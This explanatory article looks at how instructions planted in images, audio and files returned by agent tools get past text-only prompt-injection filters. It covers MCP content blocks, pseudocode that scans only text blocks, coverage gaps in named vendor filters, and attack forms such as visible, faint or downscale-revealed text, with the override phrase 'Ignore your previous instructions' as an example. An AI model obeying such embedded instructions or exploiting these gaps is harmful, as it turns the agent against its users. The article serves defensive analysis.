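# Images, audio and binary files in tool results as an unscanned route for manipulating AI agents

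## What can a tool return to an AI agent besides text?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and acting on what they return. The tools may search the web, open a mailbox, query a database or take a screenshot. The tool's output, called the tool result, goes into the model's input and can change what the agent does next. Besides text, tools can return images, audio and files of any kind, and many models now accept some of these directly. Much of the software that looks for malicious instructions in tool results reads only text, so an instruction that an attacker places in a picture or an attached document may reach the model without being scanned. How often this works, and what defenders can do about it, depends a good deal on how the content travels from the tool to the model.

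### The agent loop and indirect prompt injection

A language model cannot open a web page or click a button itself, so the program around it, the host application, does this on its behalf. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for a feature that lets Claude models operate a desktop, describes the cycle. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with an answer or with a request to call one or more tools, such as taking a screenshot or clicking at certain coordinates. The application runs those calls in an environment it controls, puts each outcome in a tool result, and sends the results back to the model with the rest of the conversation. The cycle repeats, with no further input needed from the user, until the model replies without requesting a tool or the application reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

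The model's only information about the web page or desktop comes from these results, which the host adds to the same input that holds the user's instructions. Labels mark which parts came from the user and which from a tool, but the model processes all of it as one sequence, and nothing in that process guarantees that it will treat the tool's part only as information. In indirect prompt injection, a third party exploits this by planting instructions in content an agent reads, in order to redirect the agent. (In direct prompt injection, the user types the manipulative text.) Anthropic warns developers that "instructions on webpages or contained in images might override your instructions".

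An attacker does not need access to the user's account or to the model. Whoever publishes a web page controls everything on it, including the images, and anyone who can post a comment or upload a photo there controls part of it. An email sender chooses the text and attachments that a mail tool later passes to the agent. A tool's operator has the most control, because the operator's server produces the entire result and can return any type of content, whether or not the agent asked for it. Even a well-run tool can deliver an attack. For example, a screenshot tool captures whatever is on the screen, which may include an attacker's advertisement.

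### The five content blocks of the Model Context Protocol

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A server offers the tools, and a component of the host application, the client, calls them and receives the results. Versions of the standard take their names from dates, and in August 2026 the Model Context Protocol versioning page gave 2026-07-28 as the current one. Under that version, as Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out, a tool result can carry a list of content blocks, each with a declared type. There are five types:

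- A text block holds a string of ordinary characters.
- An image block holds picture data and a label for the picture's format.
- An audio block holds sound data and a label for the sound's format.
- A resource link holds an address and a name, with an optional description, format and size, but no contents. A client that wants the contents fetches them with a separate request, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) page on resources describes.
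- An embedded resource holds the contents of a file together with its address. The contents are either text or a "blob", which can be binary data of any sort.

One result can mix several of these. A tool might return a sentence, then a chart, then another sentence.

An embedded resource with binary contents can hold many kinds of file. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the guide to the official C# library, when a tool returns data without a specified block type, the library puts image formats in image blocks, audio formats in audio blocks, and everything else in embedded resources with binary contents. PDFs, spreadsheets and compressed archives therefore all arrive in the same type of block. Embedded resources can also hold images, and the Model Context Protocol schema reference uses a PNG as an example of binary resource contents. The same picture might thus reach a client in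 an image block, inside an embedded resource or behind a link, and a check limited to image blocks would miss it in the last two cases.

Alongside the list of blocks, a result can carry "structured content", a value in JSON, the text format used for MCP messages. The standard lets the client choose which of the two to pass to the model, and clients differ. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey of MCP clients on a personal website, counts ten that forward only the content blocks, four that drop the text blocks when structured content is present, and four that forward both. The survey does not cover images, but it shows that one can infer little about what the model receives from the result a server sends.

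### Base64 and the declared media type

JSON cannot hold raw binary data, so MCP servers encode images, audio and binary files in base64, which represents every three bytes as four plain characters. It splits the 24 bits into four groups of six and assigns each of the 64 possible six-bit values a character from the capital and lowercase letters, the ten digits and two symbols. The three bytes that spell "Cat" become "Q2F0", and a 300,000-byte picture becomes a string of 400,000 characters.

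Any program can decode base64 without a key, so it isn't encryption, but it does hide the contents from a casual reader. Every PNG file starts with the same few bytes, so its base64 form always starts with "iVBORw0KGgo". The rest looks like random characters, even when the image is a photograph of a printed page, because the string encodes the compressed file and doesn't contain the page's words as text.

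A media type, also known as a MIME type, is a short label such as "image/png" or "audio/wav" that tells the recipient how to interpret the data. The Model Context Protocol schema requires it for image and audio blocks and makes it optional for resources. The sender writes the label, and nothing in the format ensures that it matches the bytes. The operator of a malicious server can mislabel data on purpose, and a developer can easily do so by mistake. According to the Model Context Protocol guide to the official Python library, the library guesses the type from the file's suffix. If a developer supplies raw bytes without naming a format, the library assumes PNG for an image and WAV for a sound, so an MP3 recording can go out labeled "audio/wav" and the client will fail to decode it.

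Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers can attach icons to their tools for display in menus. The protocol's base specification tells developers to treat an icon's declared type as advisory, determine the real type from the first bytes of the file, and reject a mismatch. The specification's page on tools has no such rule for the images and audio in tool results, which go to the model.

### What the specification requires before a result reaches the model

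Under the current Model Context Protocol specification, servers "MUST" sanitize tool outputs, and clients "SHOULD" validate tool results before passing them to the language model. In technical standards, "MUST" conventionally marks an absolute requirement, and "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that developers may depart from for good reason. The draft specification on the protocol's website has the same wording.

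Neither page defines sanitizing or validating. The only check on results that both describe in any detail compares structured content with a schema that the tool has published, and it does not cover images or audio. The stricter duty falls on the server, which helps little when the server's operator is the attacker. The specification also recommends that a human be able to refuse tool calls, and that clients show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server. These are sensible precautions against leaking data, but they apply before the result exists, so they do not keep an injected instruction out of the model's input. They can stop a harmful action that the instruction leads to, provided the user recognises it.

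The omission is at least partly deliberate. The Model Context Protocol documentation limits the standard to the exchange of context and lets each application decide how to use a language model and manage the context it receives. For files, *mcp_types*, the protocol's reference for the Python library's data types, likewise says it is "up to the client how best to render embedded resources". Whoever builds the host application therefore decides whether anything inspects a picture or a PDF.

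### How images, sounds and files enter a model

A language model computes on vectors, which are lists of numbers. A program splits text into tokens, each about the length of a short word, and looks up a vector for each one. A multimodal model also accepts images or audio, so it needs another way to convert those into vectors.

In the usual design for images, software first decodes the base64 and decompresses the file into a grid of pixels. Some providers shrink large images themselves, but for its current desktop toolset Anthropic leaves this to the host and rejects screenshots that exceed the limit. The sample code in its documentation reduces a screen of 1512 by 982 pixels to 1330 by 864. A neural network called an image encoder then cuts the grid into small square patches and turns them into the same kind of vectors that the language model uses for text tokens. These vectors join the text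 in the input sequence. Anthropic estimates that a screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, so at the reduced size each token would represent about 640 to 1,150 pixels. If small print is illegible at that scale, a Claude model can request a zoom, and the host then returns a second image showing one region of the screen in more detail.

A multimodal model can often read the words in a picture, but it reads them from the vectors. No step between the screen and the model turns those words into characters that a text filter could search.

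Models that accept audio process it in a similar way. A digital recording is a series of air pressure measurements, often 16,000 or more per second. A common design divides the series into overlapping windows of a few hundredths of a second and calculates how much energy each window contains at each frequency. The result, called a spectrogram, goes to an audio encoder that outputs vectors. Other designs work on the waveform directly. Many models do not accept audio, so a host that uses one must run speech recognition and pass on the transcript, or leave the clip out.

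Models generally have no encoder for PDFs, spreadsheets and archives, so another program must open them. The host or the model's provider may extract a PDF's text, render its pages as images, or do both. The host may also save the file to disk and let the agent open it with another tool, which returns the contents as a new tool result. Or the host may ignore the file. The sample client in the Model Context Protocol guide for C# prints text and saves images and sounds to disk, but it has no code to handle binary resources or resource links and skips both without an error message.

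### One result, three paths

Suppose a user asks an agent whether a delivery will arrive on time. The agent calls a tool on the supplier's server, which returns a line of text, a screenshot of the tracking page and the delivery notice as a PDF. In abbreviated form, the list of content blocks looks like this:

```json
[
  { "type": "text", "text": "Order 4417: in transit" },
  { "type": "image", "mimeType": "image/png",
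    "data": "iVBORw0KGgo..." },
  { "type": "resource", "resource": {
      "uri": "file:///notice.pdf",
      "mimeType": "application/pdf",
      "blob": "JVBERi0x..." } }
]
```

The table shows what form each part of a tool result takes on its way to the model when the host resizes screenshots and extracts the text of PDFs. Bold type marks each change of form.

| Where | Text block | Screenshot | PDF |
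|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's server | Characters | Pixels, then **a compressed PNG file** | A PDF file |
| On the way to the host | Characters | **Base64** | **Base64** |
| Host application | Characters | **Pixels**, then **fewer pixels**, then **a new PNG file in base64** | **The original file**, then **extracted text** |
| Model's provider | **Tokens** | **Pixels**, then **patches** | **Tokens** |
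| Model's input | **Vectors** | **Vectors** | **Vectors** |

The text block reaches the provider unchanged, so a check at any earlier point covers the same words the model will receive. If the host shrinks the screenshot, neighbouring pixels merge, so a scanner that runs before the resizing examines a different picture from the one the model receives. What the model receives from the PDF depends on the program that opens it. Text extraction can pick up words that human readers can't see on the page and can miss words that exist only in a scanned image, while a host that renders the pages as images gives the model a different version of the document.

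## Why does a text filter pass images, audio and files unread?

A text filter is a prompt-injection detector that accepts only text. It usually runs in the host application or in a gateway, a relay between the host and its tool servers. When a tool result arrives, some code extracts the text and gives it to the filter, and the host forwards the result to the model if the filter finds nothing wrong. Images, audio and files get past the filter for several reasons, and fixing one may change nothing. For example, a classifier that could read images would not help if the extraction code never passed it any.

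### What a text classifier accepts

Llama Prompt Guard 2 is an open model that Meta released to catch prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules). Both versions, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, label text "benign" or "malicious". Meta's developer documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, states that "The input is a string", meaning a sequence of characters. Wrappers that other developers write around the model have the same restriction. One of them, described on Mozilla.ai's page *Prompt Guard*, accepts a string or a list of strings.

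Like a language model, the classifier splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and assigns each token a vector. Neural network layers then adjust each vector based on the others, so the vector for "ignore" changes depending on whether "previous instructions" or "the noise" comes next. A final layer turns the result into a score for each label. The vocabulary contains whole words, word fragments, digits and punctuation, but no entries for patches of pixels or slices of sound, so a developer can't feed either one into the classifier.

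The training data was also all text. According to Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the company started from text models that Microsoft had published and trained them on harmless web data, ordinary prompts and instructions, known injections and jailbreaks, and attacks that Meta had generated or collected while testing earlier versions. The classifier learned to flag text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt is harmful or likely to work. The first version also had a label for any text that might cause a model to follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped it because it found the category too broad to be useful.

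The classifier can process up to 512 tokens at a time, which is somewhat under 400 English words. For longer inputs, Meta advises developers to split the text into segments and scan them in parallel.

Within these limits, the filter performs well by its developer's measurements. On a private benchmark, the larger version caught 97.5% of English attacks at a setting that flagged 1% of harmless prompts. On AgentDojo, a suite of agent tasks with planted instructions, it prevented 81.2% of attacks while reducing the agent's usefulness by 3%. These figures do not cover images. The same restriction applies well beyond Meta's model. Jica, Verberne and colleagues (2026) observe in *Walking the Embedding Space* that the injection defenses used in practice work on the text input and do not examine the pixels of an accompanying image.

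### Why the base64 string does not help

An image in a tool result arrives as a base64 string. A developer could therefore pass it to the classifier without getting an error, but the classifier would return a useless label.

A 300 KB screenshot becomes 400,000 characters in base64. At about four characters per token, the average for English text, that would be 100,000 tokens. The true number would be higher because a tokenizer breaks random-looking characters into shorter pieces than it does ordinary words. If the host submits the string whole and the software cuts off whatever doesn't fit, the classifier reads roughly the first 2,000 characters, about half of one percent of the file.

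Splitting the string into windows would let the classifier process all of it, but would not reveal the text shown in the screenshot. The string would fill at least 196 windows. On the hardware Meta used for its timings, the larger classifier would take about 18 seconds to process them one after another, and less in parallel. If the screenshot showed the sentence "Ignore your previous instructions" in large type, none of the windows would contain the word "ignore", because the string encodes the compressed file.

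Training a classifier on base64 strings wouldn't help much either. Changing the font of a sentence in an image, or moving it a few pixels to the left, changes the compressed bytes and therefore the string, so the classifier has no stable pattern to learn. Meta trained the existing classifier to avoid false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text, and reports that text similar to known attacks gets the highest scores. A page of base64 doesn't resemble any known attack, so the classifier will most likely label it "benign".

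Plain text files sent as binary data in an embedded resource are an exception, because decoding the base64 recovers text that the classifier can process. Decoding an image yields only pixels, so any letters in it still have to be recognised.

### The code between the tool and the classifier

In many systems, the connecting code leaves images out of what it sends to the classifier. For example, sxmc, an open-source program that links agents to MCP servers, has a function for scanning tool responses. It joins the text blocks with line breaks and searches the combined text for typical injection phrases and hidden characters. The pseudocode below follows the same outline, with a classifier in place of the phrase list.

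```
function check(result):
    texts = []
    for block in result.content:
        if block.type == "text":
            add block.text to texts

    combined = join(texts)

    if classify(combined) == "malicious":
        log("injection found")
        return nothing

    log("no injection found")
    return result
```

When the delivery result from the previous section goes through this function, the loop adds "Order 4417: in transit" to the list because that block has the type "text". It skips the screenshot and the PDF because their types are "image" and "resource", and the code has no instruction for either. The classifier receives only the order text and labels it benign. The function then writes "no injection found" to the log and returns the result.

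The function checks only `combined`, which holds one sentence, but its last line returns `result`, which holds the sentence, the screenshot and the PDF, so all three reach the model. If the tool had sent only the screenshot, `combined` would have been an empty string, and the log would probably have had the same entry.

The filter can miss text as well. An embedded resource can contain readable text, but its declared type is "resource", so a loop that keeps only text blocks skips it. The function in sxmc also ignores structured content, which is stored outside the list of content blocks and which some clients pass to the model instead of the text blocks. With such a client, the filter could check entirely different content from what the model receives from the same result.

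A developer can write this code without deciding to exempt images. The classifier takes a string, so the code collects the strings from the text blocks, and it passes every test that uses a text-only tool. An `else` branch that raises an alarm would be easy to add, but the developer would first have to think of non-text blocks and then decide what the host should do with them.

### Where the model reads the picture

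A filter that runs after the host has sent everything to the model can still miss the words in an image. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes the order of steps in Llama 4, a multimodal model from Meta. Software first builds a single sequence with the text as tokens and the image as a series of placeholders. The image encoder processes the pixels separately, and its vectors then replace the placeholders. A filter that inspected the sequence before this replacement would find only the user's words and the placeholders.

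After the replacement, the sequence contains the picture's content, but in a form that a text classifier can't use. Prompt Guard looks up its vectors in its own table, and Meta trained its layers on those vectors. Vectors from another model's image encoder represent content differently and may have a different length. If the agent's model runs on a provider's servers, the host never receives the image vectors.

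If the host transcribes audio before running the text filter, the filter can check the transcript. But Schneider (2026) points out in *Multimodal prompt injection* that many models that accept audio work without explicit text. In those cases, there may be no transcript to check.

The sender can thus choose whether a sentence reaches the model by a filtered route or an unfiltered one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) compares this to privilege escalation, the security term for gaining rights that a system did not grant. In its example, a user uploads an image of a forbidden request with a harmless message asking for help with the assignment in the image. The text filter approves the message, and the model reads the request from the image and complies. In an agent, the image can come from a third party through a tool, so the user may not know that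 it contains a request.

### Failing open and failing closed

Any scanner will eventually receive content it cannot inspect. The host then either lets the content through (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed). Security engineers often prefer to fail closed, but doing so for images can have serious drawbacks.

If a host fails closed, meaning it blocks whatever it can't scan, a ten-minute outage of the scanning service stops the agent for ten minutes. Applying the same rule to every format the text filter can't read would block all images permanently. An agent that operates a desktop relies on screenshots, so it could not work at all. A developer may therefore block unscanned content during an outage but still let images through. LiteLLM's *Model Armor*, a guide to connecting the LiteLLM gateway to a Google scanning service of that name, describes a gateway that submits several kinds of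 document for scanning but sends attachments in formats the service's file interface doesn't support, such as images, straight to the model.

Some software also fails open when a scan cannot run, as in an outage. *Model Armor*, a guide to a command-line tool that uses the same Google service, says that if Google rejects a scan request for lack of permission, the tool prints a warning and continues. The guide calls this "graceful degradation". That may be reasonable when a person is at the keyboard to read the warning, but nobody reads it when an agent runs unattended overnight.

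A "fail closed" setting may not apply to images either. *Guardrails*, the documentation for the AISIX gateway, says that when the gateway can't parse a tool result as the JSON response it expects, it withholds the result if at least one filter that reads results fails closed. If all of them fail open, the gateway lets the result through and records the reason as `unscannable_body`. But a result containing a base64 image is valid JSON, so the gateway can parse it and scan its text fields. According to the documentation, the gateway does not decode binary contents, so the image goes unread without causing a failure that would trigger the setting.

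### The cost of inspecting images

Scanning text is fast and cheap. Meta reports that on an A100, a graphics processor for data centers, the larger Prompt Guard classifies a full window of 512 tokens in 92.4 milliseconds and the smaller one in 19.3. Groq, a company that hosts models, lists the larger one at $0.04 per million tokens on its price page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*. At that price, a developer could scan 10,000 tool results, each filling the window, for about 20 cents.

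To inspect a picture, the host must decode it and then either extract its text or run a model that accepts images. A desktop agent may take a screenshot after nearly every action. If the host sends each one to a second multimodal model about as large as the agent's, it pays for the image tokens again, and the agent must wait for the verdict before continuing.

A larger model does not guarantee accurate detection. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injection detectors for web pages, tested Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, on full-page screenshots. Qwen3-VL has 30 billion parameters, about 350 times as many as the larger Prompt Guard, though parameter count is only a rough guide to running costs. Qwen3-VL's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 34 out of 100. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 79 but raised false alarms on 28% of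 the harmless screenshots, so a host that blocked on each alarm would constantly interrupt legitimate work. A detector trained for the task scored 93, with false alarms on 6%. Detecting attacks in screenshots is therefore feasible, but it takes a separate detector, and a developer who already has a cheap text filter needs a reason to look for one.

### "Clean" and "not inspected" in the log

Suppose the screenshot in the delivery result contained an instruction, and the agent followed it and sent the customer's order history to a stranger. An investigator searching the log would find "no injection found" next to the delivery tool's result and may well rule that tool out. The filter read only the sentence about order 4417, which contained no injection, but the log entry appears to cover the whole result.

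A more useful log would have an entry for each block:

```
block 1   text       inspected       no injection found
block 2   image      not inspected   unsupported type
block 3   resource   not inspected   unsupported type
```

Changing the pseudocode to produce this takes a few lines, mainly an `else` branch that notes the type of each block it skips.

Several existing products distinguish a scan that found nothing from one that never ran, though not always for tool results. Airia's *Tool Scanning* describes a check on tool names and descriptions with four possible outcomes: clean, flagged, scan error and not scanned. In Google Cloud's *Model Armor v1 API*, one field shows whether a filter ran or was skipped, and the service reports separately whether anything matched. A developer has to store both, because Google Cloud defines "no match found" to mean that no filter's criteria were met,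 which is also literally true if a filter never ran.

Numerical scores can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's *Moderation* documents a service that looks for harmful content such as harassment or violence, not for prompt injection. It checks images for some categories and only text for others, and an image sent without text gets a score of 0 in the text-only categories. Someone reading a log could think that zero means the service checked the image and found nothing. The response includes a field that lists the input types each score applies to. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film, the entry for violence lists "image" and the entry for harassment is empty.

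A count of the texts checked helps only if the log also gives the number of blocks that arrived. *Google Model Armor*, the guide to connecting Bifrost, another gateway, to the Google service, lists the number of texts evaluated among the data Bifrost records. For order 4417, a text-only check would record a 1, and an investigator couldn't tell from that alone whether one block or three had arrived.

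## Which deployed filters inspect non-text tool results?

Anthropic describes an automatic scan of images in tool results, but only for the tools Claude uses to operate a desktop. Google and Amazon sell services that can inspect images, but developers have to send them the images, and most of Google's ready-made connections forward only text. Microsoft scans tool results in a preview feature but doesn't say whether that includes images. None of the four companies documents a scan for planted instructions in audio that a tool returns.

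Google offers Model Armor. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Guardrails in Bedrock, its platform for running models, and Microsoft offers Prompt Shields in Foundry, its platform for deploying models and building agents. LiteLLM and Bifrost are gateways that pass content to services like these. The table is based on the companies' own documentation and gives the month of each version. "Not documented" means a company's description of its filter does not settle the point.

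| Filter | Text | Images | Audio | Files | Tool results | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Armor, called directly (October 2026) | Yes | JPEG, PNG, BMP | No | PDF, Word, PowerPoint, Excel, CSV, plain text | If the application submits them | No |
| Model Armor for MCP servers, Agent Gateway and Service Extensions (August 2026) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise (August 2026) | Yes | No | No | Documents, without the images inside them | Web search results and retrieved data | No |
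| Bedrock Guardrails (July 2026) | Yes | PNG, JPEG; first 100 words | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Text only, in a guardrail the developer creates |
| Prompt Shields (June 2026) | Yes | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | In preview, for some agents | For user prompts only |
| Anthropic's computer use classifiers (September 2026) | Yes | Screenshots | Not documented | Not documented | From computer use tools; others not documented | Yes |
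| OpenAI's computer use safety checks (November 2026) | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| LiteLLM with Model Armor (November 2026) | Yes | No | No | In user requests, not in tool results | Yes | No |
| Bifrost with Bedrock Guardrails (November 2026) | Yes | PNG, JPEG, with a setting | Not documented | No | Not documented | Not documented |

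### Direct calls and ready-made connections

An application can call Model Armor directly or use it through another Google product. According to Google Cloud, the direct interface accepts text, documents and images. Among the ready-made integrations, the one for Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI assistant for companies, accepts text and documents, and the rest scan only text. The text-only integrations include the three that a developer would most likely choose for tool traffic. One covers the MCP servers that Google runs. Another, Agent Gateway, checks traffic to and from the agents it manages. The third, Service Extensions, adds the check to a load balancer, which distributes network traffic among servers.

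Service Extensions, for example, would let through the screenshot and PDF in the result for order 4417 without scanning them. To scan them, the developer must write code that calls the direct interface.

Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists several restrictions the code must handle. The service accepts only one image per request and doesn't accept text with it, so the delivery result would take three requests: one for the sentence, one for the screenshot and one for the PDF. The default quota for each project is 1,200 requests a minute, enough for 400 such results. Model Armor also evaluates each request separately, so it checks the screenshot without the sentence that came with it.

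Model Armor accepts images up to 4 MB. It screens them only at Google's "us" and "eu" multi-region addresses. Requests to single-region addresses return a failure code, which the application must handle. The application must also submit the picture as an image, because Model Armor won't decode the tool result's base64 string if it arrives in a text request.

The direct interface only reports what it finds, so the application has to use that report to determine whether to withhold the image from the model.

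### How much of an image Bedrock Guardrails reads

Bedrock's image filter can look for prompt attacks, the AWS term for jailbreaks and prompt injections, only in some regions. AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* lists Northern Virginia, Oregon, Frankfurt and Tokyo. In eight others, including London and Sydney, a preview version checks images only for hate, insults, sexual content and violence. If a company keeps its data in London, the filter could therefore check a tool's screenshot for violence but not for planted instructions.

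The filter evaluates only the first 100 words of text in an image. Suppose a tool returns a picture of a 400-word page that contains a 30-word instruction to the agent. The instruction could start at any of 371 positions. The filter would evaluate all of it in 71 of them (19%), part of it in 29 (8%), and none of it in 271 (73%). These percentages assume that every position is equally likely, but an attacker can choose to place the instruction after the first 100 words.

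An ordinary page of a letter has 400 words, and the menus and headlines in a screenshot of a news site can contain 100. AWS does not define which words come first in an image with several columns or windows.

A host could work around the limit by cutting the picture into overlapping pieces with fewer than 100 words each. The filter accepts up to 20 images per request, so a picture cut into five pieces would fit in one request. But AWS also sets a limit of 25 images per second, which customers can't change, so the host could check only five such pictures a second. The host would also need another program to find roughly where the words are before cutting.

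### User inputs and tool results

A filter that can read images protects an agent only if it receives the images that tools return. According to AWS's guide to its image filter, the filter evaluates images that users send and images that models generate. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines prompt attacks as user prompts, and its example is a bank customer who tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and act as a chef. Neither guide mentions tool results.

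What the filter checks also depends on how the application calls the model. With InvokeModel, one of Bedrock's basic calls, the developer must tag the user's words, and the filter checks only the tagged part for prompt attacks. Without tags, it does not check for them at all. The tags keep the filter from flagging the developer's own instructions ("You are a banking assistant"), which look much like an attack. A developer who wants tool results checked would presumably have to tag them too, but neither guide shows how to tag a picture.

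AWS also offers a call, ApplyGuardrail, that checks content without running a model. Its sample code submits a sentence and a picture together, which Model Armor does not allow. Bedrock customers could build the missing check themselves by having the host call ApplyGuardrail on each tool result before passing the result on, subject to the limits on regions and words.

According to Microsoft's documentation, Prompt Shields can scan for indirect prompt injection when a tool responds. Microsoft calls these attacks "document attacks", as distinct from "user prompt attacks", and "document" covers emails and web pages as well as files. The description doesn't mention images or file formats.

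Other evidence suggests that Prompt Shields reads only text. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, an older overview that was still online in December 2025, describes the feature as scanning text, with a limit of 10,000 characters for the prompt and another 10,000 in total for up to five documents. A separate image service has categories for sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm, but none for injections. When MuleSoft's gateway uses Prompt Shields, it sends requests to an Azure address that ends in "text:shieldPrompt".

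Prompt Shields probably scans only text, although Microsoft lists user prompt injection among the risks it checks by default for models that accept images or audio. That check may read only the words the user typed, and the list covers prompts rather than tool results, so it doesn't show whether a screenshot from a tool is scanned. A developer who relies on Prompt Shields should test it with a harmless picture of an instruction.

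As of June 2026, the tool-response scan was in preview, and Microsoft limited it to agents built with the Foundry Agent Service. Agents built elsewhere didn't get it, even if they used a model hosted on Foundry.

### Scans by the model's provider

Anthropic and OpenAI run the models themselves, so they can inspect a screenshot when it arrives at their servers, even if the host has no filter. Anthropic's classifiers scan what its computer use tools return, including screenshots, without the developer having to enable them.

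When a classifier finds a possible injection, the system leaves the image in place and steers the model to check whether the instruction came from the user before acting on it. Anthropic acknowledges that this protection won't suit every application, such as one that runs without a human there to answer, and developers can ask the company's support team to turn it off.

Anthropic does not mention images from other tools in its description of the scan. If a developer writes a screenshot tool and connects it through MCP, the model may receive the same picture that the computer use tool would have returned, but the description gives no assurance that a classifier will scan it. The same is true of product photos from a shop's server or charts from a database tool.

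Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a help page for an agent that works on the user's own machine, says the system scans for signs of prompt injection while Claude uses the computer. The page doesn't specify which types of content the scan covers. Claude first uses a connector, such as Gmail or Slack, if one is available, then a browser, and uses the screen only as a last resort. A picture attached to an email might therefore reach the model through a connector, but the page describes the scan only for computer use.

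OpenAI gives fewer details. Its computer tool can return "pending safety checks" that an application must deal with before continuing, and the sample program in OpenAI's November 2026 guide stops when it receives one. The guide's text doesn't explain what the checks inspect. In a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a user posted a check with the code `malicious_instructions`, so some component was then looking for planted instructions while the agent worked on a desktop. The post doesn't establish whether that component read the screenshots, and OpenAI has since replaced the preview version of the tool.

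For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now recommends a different method, in which the model writes short scripts and the application runs them. The screenshots then come back as ordinary function output, so a developer can't assume that checks attached to the computer tool also apply to them.

The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Computer use* guide describes no filter that would find injections for developers. It tells them to treat screenshots, tool outputs and PDFs as untrusted, and to accept only the user's direct instructions as permission. If something on the screen looks like an injection, the guide says the agent should stop and ask the user.

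### PDFs and other files

Model Armor's direct interface extracts and scans text from PDFs, the common Microsoft Office formats, CSV files and plain text files. It does not screen images inside files, including the pages of a scanned PDF. Its list of supported types does not include compressed archives.

LiteLLM, which uses this interface, treats the same PDF differently depending on whether it comes from a user or an MCP tool. According to LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor*, the gateway decodes a PDF that a user attaches to a request and submits it for scanning. If the PDF is larger than 4 MB or its base64 is damaged, LiteLLM blocks the request by default. For MCP tool results, "Only text is scanned", and images, audio and embedded resources pass through unchanged. LiteLLM therefore doesn't scan a delivery notice when the supplier's server returns it in an embedded resource, but may scan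 it later if the host attaches it to the next model request in a format the gateway recognizes.

The gateway reads more of a tool result's text than the function in the previous section does. It submits the text values in the structured content as well as those in the content blocks. If the text is too long for Model Armor to scan in full, LiteLLM treats this as an error and withholds the result by default.

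When Bifrost uses Bedrock Guardrails with the image setting on, it can extract PNG and JPEG images from chat traffic and send them to AWS, but it does not send PDFs or other files. Its documentation doesn't state whether these include images in tool results. Any image that reaches AWS is still subject to the 100-word limit.

### Default settings

Most of these checks run only if a developer turns them on, and sample code can influence that choice. A new Bedrock guardrail filters only text unless the developer also selects images. AWS publishes a sample program that turns on image filtering for sexual content, violence, hate and insults, but sets the prompt-attack filter to text only. A developer who copies it might reasonably think its image scanning also covers injections.

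If a Foundry agent has no guardrail (Microsoft's name for a set of checks) of its own, it uses its model's guardrail. Microsoft's published defaults for models include a check for user prompt attacks but not for document attacks. The default settings therefore check what the user types for jailbreak attempts but don't check tool results for embedded instructions, even in plain text. A guardrail assigned to the agent completely replaces the model's, so tool results also go unscanned if the developer leaves tool responses out of the new guardrail.

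Foundry also has an option called spotlighting, which converts third-party documents to base64 so the model treats them as less trustworthy. It is off by default and doesn't yet work for agents.

Developers must also turn on scanning in the gateways. LiteLLM scans tool results only if the developer adds a mode named `post_mcp_call`. Unless the developer also turns on `default_on`, the scan applies only to requests that name the filter or come from an access key or team it is assigned to. Bifrost can use Prompt Shields as well as Bedrock. *Configuring Azure AI Content Safety in Bifrost*, a guide from the gateway's maker, Maxim AI, says that both injection checks are off until someone enables them. The guardrails are available only in Bifrost's enterprise edition.

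An enabled scan may not block anything. Google's integrations have an "inspect only" mode, which records a suspected injection but lets the content continue to the model. Google recommends starting in this mode to see how many false alarms occur, then switching to blocking. The records depend on Cloud Logging, a separate service. If it is off, Model Armor can detect an injection in a tool's text and let it through without leaving a record for the developer.

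## How can an image carry instructions to an agent?

Researchers have used images to redirect multimodal models since at least 2023. *Abusing images and sounds for indirect instruction injection in multi-modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan et al., 2023) extended indirect prompt injection from text to images and audio. It tested adversarial perturbations, which are small computed changes that alter a model's behavior while people notice little or nothing, on two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. *Image hijacks* (Bailey et al., 2023) showed that images could make a model output text of the attacker's choice, leak the contents of its input, ignore its safety training or accept a false claim. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) reports that these hijacks had a success rate of 80% or higher against LLaVA.

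Both groups had full access to the models' parameters, so they could calculate how changing any pixel would affect the output. Most companies keep their commercial models' parameters secret, but an attacker has other options, some of which require no calculation. The table lists the main forms that instructions in an image can take.

| Form | What the attacker must know | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|
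| Visible words | That the model can read text in images, and roughly how large the image will be on arrival | The instruction |
| Faint words | How much contrast the model needs, which trial and error can reveal | An ordinary picture, perhaps with a slight texture |
| Words that appear after shrinking | How the system resizes images, and to what size | An ordinary picture at full size |
| Adversarial perturbations | The model's parameters, or public models similar enough to stand in for it | An ordinary picture, sometimes with visible grain |
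| Pictures that suggest a command | What the agent can do, and how the model is likely to interpret the pictures | A row of icons or drawings |

### Words that anyone can read

The simplest method is to write the instruction as text in the image, which researchers call typographic injection. Developers train multimodal models to read signs, forms and screenshots because users ask about them, so the models can also read instructions addressed to them.

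A person who looked at the image would see the instruction too, but the user may see only the agent's final answer. Even a user who watches the screen may mistake a line of text in a banner for an advertisement.

In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (March 2026), Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues measured how reliably a model follows visible instructions in an image. They wrote 12 instructions to output a set word instead of describing the picture, and printed them in bright purple across the middle of ordinary photographs. They sent each image to OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo five times. The model obeyed 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the wording, and two of the 12 instructions worked on every attempt.

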